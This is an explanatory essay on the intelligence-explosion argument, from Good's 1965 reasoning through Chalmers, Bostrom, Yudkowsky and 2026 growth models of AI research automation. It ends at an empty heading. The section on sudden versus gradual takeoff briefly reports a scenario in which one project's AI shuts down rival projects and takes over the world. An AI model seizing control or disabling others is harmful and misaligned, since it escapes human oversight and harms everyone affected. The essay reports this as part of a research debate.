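# The intelligence explosion: the argument that AI could rapidly improve itself, and how strange the resulting world might be

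## What an intelligence explosion is

An intelligence explosion is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress caused by AI itself, in which advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. The phrase comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and reasoned that such a machine could also design better machines. Many later writers prefer the word superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

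Two claims have grown out of Good's idea. The feedback claim is that AI systems could do the research that produces better AI systems, and that this loop could keep accelerating. The strangeness claim is that the world after an intelligence explosion would be much less familiar than mainstream forecasts depict. In those forecasts, which come from economists, official bodies, expert panels and forecasting platforms, institutions and growth rates change gradually. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge emphasized strangeness. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he called superhuman intelligence the essence of the event, and thought that without it the world would get only a glut of technology that it never properly absorbed.

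### Either claim can hold without the other

An intelligence explosion could leave daily life much the same for a good while, as the AI company Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). More intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward. Chan, Winter and colleagues similarly concede in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that even AI that outperforms people across the board might not speed up invention much, because experiments take time, new materials need supply chains, and regulators have rules to enforce. Growth in intelligence could also level off well below any ultimate limit, for instance because the starting system has some built-in weakness, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

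A person can also accept that an intelligence explosion would make the world strange without expecting one to happen. Slower progress could also bring much of the strangeness. In his introduction to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), a sceptical essay by the futurist Ramez Naam, the economics writer Noah Smith wrote that the AI of 2040 "is going to look godlike" whether or not there is an explosion first. Anthropic expects major changes even if AI capabilities froze at their mid-2026 level, since a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000.

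So evidence about the pace of work inside an AI laboratory settles little about farms, hospitals or courts. The two claims need separate evidence.

### How AI progress is made

The companies that build the most capable AI models employ thousands of researchers between them. Anthropic divides the work into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the machines and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run and interpret the results.

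Their main tool is computing power, or compute, which they use in three ways. Experiment compute is for testing research ideas, often on small models whose results researchers extrapolate to large ones. Training compute is for building the model, in a run that can last three months or more. Inference compute is for running the finished model, for customers and now also for the AI agents that do research inside the company. All three uses share the same stock of chips, so a company that runs more AI researchers has less compute left for their experiments.

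Models also need data, which has historically been text from the internet and demonstrations by human experts. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 new internet text will probably arrive too slowly for AI to keep improving even at its present pace. Recent gains in mathematics and programming have relied on a different source of data. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the attempts, and the model learns from which ones succeeded. This works best where checking is quick and easy, but in biology, for example, the check may be a slow and noisy laboratory experiment.

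Algorithms, the recipes for building and training a model, also improve. A few improvements have been large advances, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Anthropic describes most of the rest as a routine of scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements alone double the efficiency of training about every four and a half months, or roughly a sixfold gain in a year.

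AI software consists of algorithms, data and code, and the hardware consists of chips. Researchers can use a software improvement in further research almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Most of the current debate is about a software intelligence explosion, one driven by better software alone while the stock of chips stays fixed.

### Efficiency and capability

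A software improvement can raise efficiency, which is how much AI work a unit of compute yields, or capability, which is the range of tasks AI can do. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 1,000 AI researchers. If someone finds a way to run the same model on half the compute, the company can run 2,000 of them, each as capable as before. If the discovery instead makes training twice as efficient, the company can train the same model with half the compute, or use the full amount to train a model that does things the previous one could not.

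Chan and colleagues estimate how large the AI research workforce could be. They estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. A token is the fragment of text that a language model reads or writes in one step. In a test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by this number gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten either way. This makes the large assumption that AI can match human experts at this work while costing no more to run than today's systems.

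It is unclear whether more workers can substitute for better ones. Chan and colleagues note that a very large number of mediocre researchers may not equal one genius. Nobody knows how to combine gains in number and ability into a single measure of software quality, so modellers often track only efficiency. Ord objects that such a model describes an efficiency or labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He treats the result as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on capability. But he doubts that unlimited compute would produce an AI that excels at everything, because current training methods may stall on tasks where no program can check the answer.

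### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps design better AI, which then helps more in turn. Writers use the term in a wide and a narrow sense, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion. Ord uses it for everything from mostly human research with a little AI help to research that AI does by itself, whether the gains explode, settle into a moderate speed-up or fizzle out. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and wrote that in that sense "we are not there yet".

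In the wide sense used here, the intelligence explosion began years ago. Ord lists AI that found better procedures for training neural networks in 2016 and AI that found a faster way to multiply matrices in 2022. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic adopted.

Recursive self-improvement does not always lead to an explosion. Better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips, without causing runaway progress. The outcome depends on how much each round of improvement contributes to the next. Suppose one round makes AI 40% better at research. If the gains then halve each round, to 20%, 10%, 5% and so on, AI levels off at about twice its starting ability. If every round brings 40%, ten rounds multiply the starting level by 29. If the gains themselves grow from round to round, progress outpaces any steady rate. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine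 Intelligence Research Institute, an early writer on the subject, identified the size of these returns as the key issue in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and called them the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

Anthropic describes three possible futures that cover a similar range. In the first, progress stalls while today's AI spreads through the economy. In the second, AI takes over most of the research while people still choose its direction, and the company thinks this is probably where things are heading. In the third, AI builds its successors alone. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though they think newer systems are likely approaching it.

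### The shapes of growth

People describe an explosion as exponential, super-exponential or singular, and the words are not interchangeable. The table starts each kind of growth at 1.

| Growth | Rule | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Add 1 every year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Exponential | Double every year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
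| Super-exponential | Multiply by 2, then 4, then 8, and so on | 1 | 2 | 8 | 64 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| Singular | First doubling takes 2 years, each later one half as long as the last | 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | Infinite | None |

Super-exponential growth eventually outpaces every exponential, because its growth rate rises without limit. Singular growth does that too, and would also reach infinity at a finite date. The singular row follows a toy model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 and that Ord retells. If AI researchers run on computers, and their work keeps doubling the speed of computers, then each doubling halves the wait for the next. The waits of two years, one year, six months and so on add up to four years. Growth in this row looks unremarkable for most of that time, and only catches up with steady growth at year 3.

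The usual equation for the loop is dA/dt = kA^p. Here A is the quality of the AI, dA/dt is the speed at which that quality rises, k is a constant, and p sets how strongly present quality feeds further gains. Growth is steady when p is 0, exponential when p is 1, and singular when p is above 1. No value of p produces the growth in the table's third row, which is faster than any exponential but finite at every date. Ord shows that this is a quirk of the formula, since replacing the right-hand side with A log(A) does produce such growth. He also thinks real loops are more likely to behave like the third row than the fourth, because growth can be singular only if the time each trip round the loop takes, which he calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero fast enough.

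Even Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Modellers expect the curve to fit for a while, then stop fitting when growth runs into some limit. AI could still advance through an enormous range of capabilities before then.

The shape also depends on the scale used to measure progress. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the rating system for chess players. But their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. A popular measure for AI in general is the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would take. Ord warns that an AI could reach an infinite time horizon just by becoming perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, while still lacking creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

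An intelligence explosion doesn't require a speed-up that keeps growing. The definition at the start of this section depends on how much progress happens in a given time, so a constant speed-up can meet it if it is large enough. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up then stopped growing, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks, and Ord thinks many of the dangers would come with it.

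### The debate in 2026

The question became urgent in 2026 because outsiders began to find signs that AI was speeding up its own development inside a leading company. The independent evaluator METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Weeks earlier, Chan and colleagues, including senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, had urged governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion.

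They themselves think the existing evidence, though preliminary, is consistent with an explosion from software alone. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is bolder. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he stands by his forecast of superintelligence by 2030. Naam agrees that AI is already helping to improve AI, but calculates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith summarises in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. Smith himself now doubts that the explosion is the right thing to argue about. Anthropic expects that even if AI came to build itself, bottlenecks outside the laboratory would determine how quickly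 most people felt the effects.

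## The original argument

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the idea to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and to a passage that Good wrote in 1959. Good's 1965 version became the standard one. It is only a few sentences long and leaves out a step in the argument.

### Good's premises

Set out in order, Good's reasoning is:

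1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
4. Each new machine can do the same in its turn.
5. So machine intelligence will explode and leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 is sounder than it looks. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *The Singularity* (2010) that because people designed the first machine, a better designer than people should be able to improve on that machine. Good never stated step 4, though Ord finds it implicit in the text.

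Step 5 depends on an unstated premise, that each machine improves on the last by enough for the gains to keep mounting up. Good didn't specify how much better each machine would be. The table shows ability after a number of generations, starting from 1, for different patterns of gain.

| Gain in each generation | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.33 | 2.59 | 117 |
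| 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, halving | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.18 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 10%, then a half, a third, a quarter of that, and so on | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.19 | 1.33 | 1.56 |

With steady gains of 10%, the machines pass 100 times the starting level in the 49th generation, while gains that halve each generation level off near 1.21 times that level. The bottom row never levels off, but it takes more than 600 generations to double. In every row each machine designs a better successor, as Good supposed, yet only the top row looks like an explosion. Even there, the speed depends on the length of a generation, since 49 generations take less than a year at a week each and almost a century at two years each.

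Good also concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Chalmers and Yudkowsky both quote that sentence without the condition, but Gizmodo includes it.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers restated the argument as explicit premises so that a critic has to say which part is wrong. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which is at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", and he defines a defeater as anything that stops people or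 machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems.

He bases the first premise partly on the brain. If the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to copy how it works. He also argues that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but improving the process doesn't produce geniuses. Copying a brain has the same drawback, since a perfect copy is only as clever as the original. A learning algorithm is more promising, because engineers can improve the algorithm and extend the training. Chalmers thought in 2010 that this method was more likely to succeed than writing an AI's program by hand, and companies now build AI this way.

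The third premise supplies the step missing from Good's argument. Chalmers calls it the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its maker, every later generation then gains at least 10%, as in the top row of the table. At that rate, intelligence reaches 100 times the starting level within 49 generations, so the thesis doesn't have to hold forever.

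The thesis could still fail, since there may be a ceiling on intelligence, or cleverer systems may not be better designers. Chalmers takes diminishing returns most seriously, and illustrates them with the halving gains in the table. He replies that small differences in ability can have huge effects, as when Turing designed a computer and an average person would have designed nothing of importance. But one invention early in a field is weak evidence about how hard later ones will be, and later critics such as the philosopher David Thorstad and the AI researcher François Chollet have emphasized diminishing returns. Chalmers also concedes that the thesis can be true on one scale of intelligence and false on another, such as a logarithmic one, so he limits it to scales that roughly match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

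Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that intelligence is a single thing. Chalmers shows that the argument doesn't require it to be. It needs only one ability that can be used to improve itself. If better programmers create still better programmers, for example, programming ability will explode, and so will any other ability that rises with it. But other abilities won't necessarily rise with it. A machine could become extremely good at programming and stay mediocre at making peace, and Chalmers finds the link to science more plausible than the link to happiness.

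Chalmers thinks defeaters are the most serious obstacles. War could wreck the industries that AI depends on, or energy or money could run short, as shortages end most feedback loops in nature. He thinks it more likely that somebody will decide to stop. Governments might ban the work, or an AI+ might realize that creating a successor is against its own interests. When Chalmers raised the possibility of a ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not impose one, because a foreign power would then probably get there first.

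Chalmers's conclusion is also much weaker than an intelligence explosion in the sense used here. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades. All his premises could be true even if superintelligence arrived most of a century after human-level AI. He suspects the later steps would go faster because the machines would run on hardware much faster than brains, but that is an additional assumption.

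### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom concentrated on speed. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains a formula for it:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom gave no units for either, as Benthall complains in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), so nobody can use the formula to calculate when an explosion would happen. It is still useful for working out what an explosion would require.

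Suppose an AI does all the work of improving itself, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to I, the two cancel out and intelligence grows steadily. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to I², which would make it infinite in a finite time. Benthall allows for help from outside researchers and finds the same contrast between constant and rising recalcitrance. He writes that there would be no intelligence explosion in the rising case.

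He is wrong to add that Bostrom never considered this. Bostrom expected easy improvements to run out eventually, as they already have for improving human minds through diet and public health. Bostrom's claim was about the period just after AI reaches human level. Recalcitrance might be low then because a single missing insight had been holding back progress, or because the AI had not yet read most of what humanity has written and could become much more capable by reading the internet. Its owners could also buy it more hardware.

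Meanwhile, effort would rise, at first because success would attract money and researchers. Then the project would reach what Bostrom called the crossover, where the AI itself supplies most of the effort that improves it. He sorted takeoffs, the possible transitions from human-level AI to superintelligence, into slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years), and fast (minutes to days). He thought a slow takeoff was the least likely.

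*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to this part of the book, illustrates how far off the crossover can be. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its time, so it makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. This is a real feedback loop, but nobody would notice it. A surge in funding does not guarantee faster progress either. Rich countries' spending on renewable energy research rose sharply around 1980, but the guide finds surprisingly little trace of this in measures of how the technologies improved. Bostrom's argument requires both a large rise in effort and a crossover within reach, and he did not quantify either.

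### Yudkowsky's returns

Yudkowsky uses the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, to show why the exact size of the returns on cognitive reinvestment matters. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces is called k. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and cannot sustain itself if k is below 1.

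The physicist Enrico Fermi had his team pull a neutron-absorbing rod out of a uranium pile six inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Fermi then ordered another twelve inches and predicted that the count would keep rising. It doubled every two minutes until his team shut the pile down. The average number of new fissions caused by each fission, known as k, was only 1.0006, and the doubling took minutes only because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. If k had been 1.0006 without these delayed neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. A tiny increase in the return from each fission was enough to make the reaction run away, while the delay limited how fast it grew.

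Yudkowsky used the pile to sort opinions by the value of k they imply, not as evidence about AI. Someone who thinks k is below 1 expects self-improvement to fizzle out, perhaps because a tenfold increase in work adds only one unit of performance. In that case, 1,000 units of work produce a performance of 3. Adding those 3 units back into the work raises performance to only 3.0013, and further rounds barely change it. A k far above 1 would mean an explosion, while a k slightly above 1 would mean growth like that of the world economy, which has used its discoveries to make more discoveries for decades and grown roughly exponentially.

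He expects the explosion largely because of the evidence from human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus*, an early human species, to modern humans as it took to get from the more ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that better brains did not become drastically harder to produce. An AI could also use its discoveries to give itself a larger or faster brain, which people have never been able to do.

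This is decent evidence that there is no barrier just below human intelligence. It is much weaker evidence about levels above human intelligence, where an explosion would have to happen. Yudkowsky calls the comparison "incredibly oversimplified". The argument also requires a link between evolution and engineering. He argues that engineers, unlike natural selection, can plan ahead, so each stage should be no harder for them. He admits that progress in the two could still follow curves of different shapes. For example, engineers might take 80 years to match *Homo erectus* and another 90 to match modern humans, though he would be astonished if they did.

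Yudkowsky also thought that Good had set the starting point too high. To begin improving itself, an AI need only beat people at building AI, not at everything. He put the likely threshold somewhere in the very wide range between a good program for optimising other programs and many sped-up copies of the mathematician John von Neumann.

### Sudden or gradual

People who agreed that AI would transform the world still disagreed about whether one project would do it suddenly. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008 and again in a live debate in 2011. Hanson thought the change would be more gradual, though still fast. According to Yudkowsky, he predicted that machine intelligence would make the world economy double somewhere between once a month and once a year. But he expected the whole economy to speed up together. Yudkowsky also attributes to him the view that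 no single AI would matter much beside an economy of seven billion people, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed this summary.

The disagreement depends partly on how easily improvements spread. Yudkowsky asks why, if knowledge breeds more knowledge, the most advanced country hasn't left the others far behind. He answers that knowledge spreads across borders. In 2013 China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could cheaply import what others had already worked out. Human ancestors did leave chimpanzees behind, because their genetic improvements never spread to chimpanzees.

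In Yudkowsky's most extreme local takeoff, AI improvements behave like those genes. There are few leading projects, they keep their methods secret, and their systems differ so much that an improvement to one is useless to the rest. One project then finds a better algorithm and is the only one to pass k = 1. Its lead of seven days grows into a large technological advantage, and its AI can shut down its rivals. At the opposite extreme, there are many projects with similar systems, and a developer earns more by selling an improvement to all of them than by keeping it, so projects that fall behind catch up and none gets far ahead.

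Yudkowsky leaned towards the local version, mainly because he expected returns so large that they would outweigh everything else. An AI that could use a discovery to take over the world would have no reason to sell it. But open-source chess programs had improved faster because their makers shared what they learned, and he came to regard the shared version as "not completely unthinkable".

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 for a gradual takeoff. He reasoned that before there is incredibly powerful AI, there will be AI that is merely very powerful, and it will already have changed the economy a great deal. He expected years between the two. He proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period, or grows about 19% a year, before it first doubles within one year. A slow takeoff in this sense would have larger effects sooner than a fast one,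 and growth would still be far faster than any in history.

However, the test measures the economy, and AI could behave differently. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides output into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. The AI part can grow steadily for years while it is too small to affect the total. When it overtakes the rest, output can jump without a slow doubling first, even though the technology has improved steadily.

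### How the predictions have fared

The early predictions about timing were wrong. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later dropped, according to Chalmers. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. His view can't be fully judged until 2040, but it looks less safe now that AI writes most of the code at a leading laboratory. Good was more accurate about design. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", and the most capable AI of 2026 runs on very large artificial neural networks.

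One of Bostrom's reasons for expecting a fast takeoff largely no longer applies. He imagined an AI that reached human level and then read the internet. *Superintelligence 6* includes the objection that developers would surely have used such an obvious resource earlier. In fact, developers trained language models on much of the internet, and companies spent heavily on hardware, well before any model matched people in all areas. Neither can now provide the sudden boost that Bostrom had in mind.

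Yudkowsky's conditions for a local takeoff have been partly met. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and they keep many of their methods secret, as he assumed. But their designs have converged on the transformer, which Hanson's side would have expected, and no company has gained a large lead over its rivals.

Christiano's test is still unresolved, because world output is nowhere near doubling in four years. His broader expectation has held up well so far, since AI became useful in ordinary work, and in AI research itself, years before anyone had built a superintelligence. That is evidence against the most abrupt scenarios, in which an obscure project goes from achieving little to dominating the world within days. It is weaker evidence against a sudden change later, because gradual progress can come before one. In Chicago, the neutron count rose and levelled off after each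 pull of the control rod until the final pull, when it kept rising.

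## The case for an explosion from software alone

Good, Chalmers and Bostrom all left open how much each round of self-improvement would add. In the modern argument, this is a quantity that researchers can try to estimate from the history of AI. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson present the argument in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very capable AI. They imagine AI that can replace every researcher and engineer at a leading AI company whose job could be done remotely. They assume the stock of chips stays fixed from then on, and ask whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating.

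Companies would keep buying chips, so assuming that they stop makes an explosion harder to achieve. Eth and Davidson chose this assumption because, if software alone could cause an explosion, the years it takes to build chip factories would give the world no time to prepare. Many proposals for governing AI also rely on counting chips or measuring the compute used in a training run, and rapid software progress would soon make those measures obsolete.

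Chan and colleagues presented the argument to governments in September 2026. Their group of 22 includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. It also includes Eth and Davidson, so this paper is not independent support for theirs.

### A workforce of millions

Both papers assume that AI will take over all of AI research. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) put the chance of this by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, a view he said he had reached reluctantly. Chan and colleagues, as a group, are less definite. They note that METR's time horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects that take people several months. But AI could complete long projects and still be unable to do every part of the job,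 and a few tasks that still needed people could limit how fast everything else goes.

If full automation arrives, the new workforce could be enormous, because training a model takes far more compute than running a copy of it. Chan and colleagues divided the tokens that OpenAI can generate in a day by the tokens in a day's research, and estimated a workforce of 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

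The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, where the estimate depends heavily on how many AI tokens are treated as equivalent to a given amount of human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, the 19 trillion tokens that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced each day were equivalent to 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do an hour's worth of human programming, which reduces the number to between 2.4 million and 24 million. Epoch AI settled on 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. A cruder method, dividing OpenAI's compute by an estimate of the brain's, gives only about 100,000 workers, which is still roughly ten times the combined staff of the leading AI companies.

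These figures would be too high if the first AI able to do all the research needed much more computing power to run than today's systems. Eth and Davidson consider an AI that has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

That cost would probably fall quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the price of a given level of AI performance has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. Some of that drop comes from cheaper hardware. If prices kept falling at the same rate, a fixed budget would buy 100 times as many AI researchers in under two years. Chan and colleagues point out that the number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold.

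Proponents of a software explosion argue that progress would probably slow dramatically if AI companies had a tenth as many researchers, or if the researchers worked a tenth as fast. This is a fair reason to think that the amount of research labor matters, but it doesn't follow that ten times as many researchers would speed progress up by as much. A restaurant with one oven would suffer badly if it lost nine of its ten cooks, but would gain much less from hiring ninety more.

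### Speeding up or fizzling out

The arrival of millions of AI researchers would abruptly speed up research. In 2025 Eth and Davidson estimated that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, and guessed that the speedup might cut this to a month or two. Progress could still slow again, because the easiest improvements are made first. For progress to keep accelerating, the workforce has to grow faster than improvements get harder to find.

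Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is twice as efficient. The same chips can then run two AI researchers, who start on the next doubling. The table extends their two examples to a fourth doubling and adds the borderline case between them.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Fizzle: papers needed | Fizzle: months | Steady: papers needed | Steady: months | Explosion: papers needed | Explosion: months |
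|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 8 | 2 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 16 | 2 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Improvements get harder to find in all three cases. In the fizzle, each doubling of the software takes three times as many papers as the last, with only twice as many researchers to write them, so the waits between doublings grow. In the explosion, each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers, so the waits shrink. Taken literally, the shrinking waits add up to eight months, by which time the software would have doubled infinitely often. In the third case, which divides the other two, each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, so the waits stay the same.

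Human population growth has accelerated through a loop of this kind, as Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* More people meant more farmers and more people to think of better ways to farm, which allowed the land to feed still more people. The population took about 1,100 years to go from 200 million to 400 million and 660 years to double again. The doubling from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion took only 40 years. Growth has slowed since, and Davidson and colleagues expect any accelerating loop to slow eventually too, following an S-shaped curve.

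### The equation behind the argument

Chan and colleagues express the same race as an equation that economists use for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

As before, A is quality, in this case of the software, and E is the amount of effective research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, but if λ is 0.5, it raises the speed by only about 41%, because researchers get in each other's way or repeat each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The model leaves out compute and data, on the assumption that neither runs short.

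Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of quality:

growth rate = A^(−β) × E^λ

While people do the research, E depends on hiring. Better software lowers the growth rate through β, and more labour raises it through λ. These effects cancel, and the growth rate holds steady, when quality grows λ/β times as fast as labour. This ratio is the returns to research, r. It is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the number of researchers grows by 10% a year and quality by 15%, r is 1.5. So researchers can estimate r from past growth, before AI takes over the research.

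Full automation links labour to quality. If the software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the growth rate gives:

growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1, and every improvement in quality raises the growth rate. If the two are equal, r is 1 and growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, r is below 1 and growth slows. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 for the fizzle and 1.7 for the explosion.

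The step from E to kA is safest for gains in efficiency. When an improvement produces smarter AI researchers instead of more of them, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective size of the workforce still rises in proportion. They call this assumption potentially questionable, but it could also be too cautious if ability matters more than numbers.

Ord starts from the same equation but uses the letter r for something else. Multiplying the last growth rate by A gives dA/dt = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β), and his r is the exponent, 1 + λ − β, which appeared as p in the first section. The two versions of r pass 1 at the same point, so either one shows whether progress accelerates, but their values can otherwise differ a good deal. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, Chan and colleagues' r is 2 and Ord's is 1.25.

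Eth and Davidson guessed that r was between about 1 and 4 in 2025. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips, where researchers could not keep running larger experiments. Within that range, progress could either slow down (r below 1) or speed up (r above 1). Suppose software quality is doubling every month when full automation arrives. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and five doublings, a 32-fold gain, take about 300 days. If r is 3, each doubling is 37% shorter than the last, and the same gain takes about 74 days.

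The slower case is a fizzle by definition, but it would not feel like one. Eth and Davidson liken the first year's gain to a year of progress at the 2025 rate from software, better chips and higher spending combined, and it would come when AI could already do all the research at a leading company. Steady exponential growth requires r to be exactly 1, which seems unlikely to happen by chance. But they suggest that people might keep growth steady by adding barriers when progress seemed too fast and removing them when it seemed too slow, much as governments tightened and relaxed lockdowns during COVID-19.

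### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. These values are averages of the estimates that Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* derives for three areas of AI research. λ exceeds β by 0.39, so each doubling of quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

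The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which matches the recent pace of software progress. Each later doubling takes about three-quarters as long as the one before, so the ninth takes about half a month. After these nine doublings, about 17 months in all, the software is 512 times better and progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

This is an illustration, and different assumptions would make the date earlier or later. AI has taken over all the research when the first doubling begins, but that doubling still takes as long as one does now, as if millions of new researchers made no immediate difference. If their arrival cut the first doubling to one month, the low end of Eth and Davidson's guess, the nine doublings would take less than four months.

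A λ of 1.40 is also surprisingly high. It means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues warn that extra researchers duplicate each other's work. Ord notes that λ is at most 1 in the economic model that Chan and colleagues borrowed. Lowering λ to 1 and keeping r the same lengthens the 17 months to about 23. The result therefore depends much more on r being above 1 than on the exact value of λ.

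The end of the calculation is the least reliable part. If the doubling times kept shrinking, quality would become infinite after about 19 months, less than two months after progress had become ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues accept that this is impossible, since some problems must be solved in sequence and chips can run only so fast. They add that economists have tested such equations on technologies that improve by a few percent a year, far more slowly than AI would in an intelligence explosion.

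The standard equation assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. The economist Phil Trammell challenges this assumption in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). No number of engineers, he points out, could double the output of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually several times over. He argues that an explosion also requires steady improvement in the tools for dividing up research and combining the results. If these tools improve too slowly, automation could make growth faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. Hardly anyone has measured how quickly they improve. Trammell still expects a technological explosion, but he thinks that r above 1 is not enough to show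 that one will happen or to predict when.

### Why software comes first

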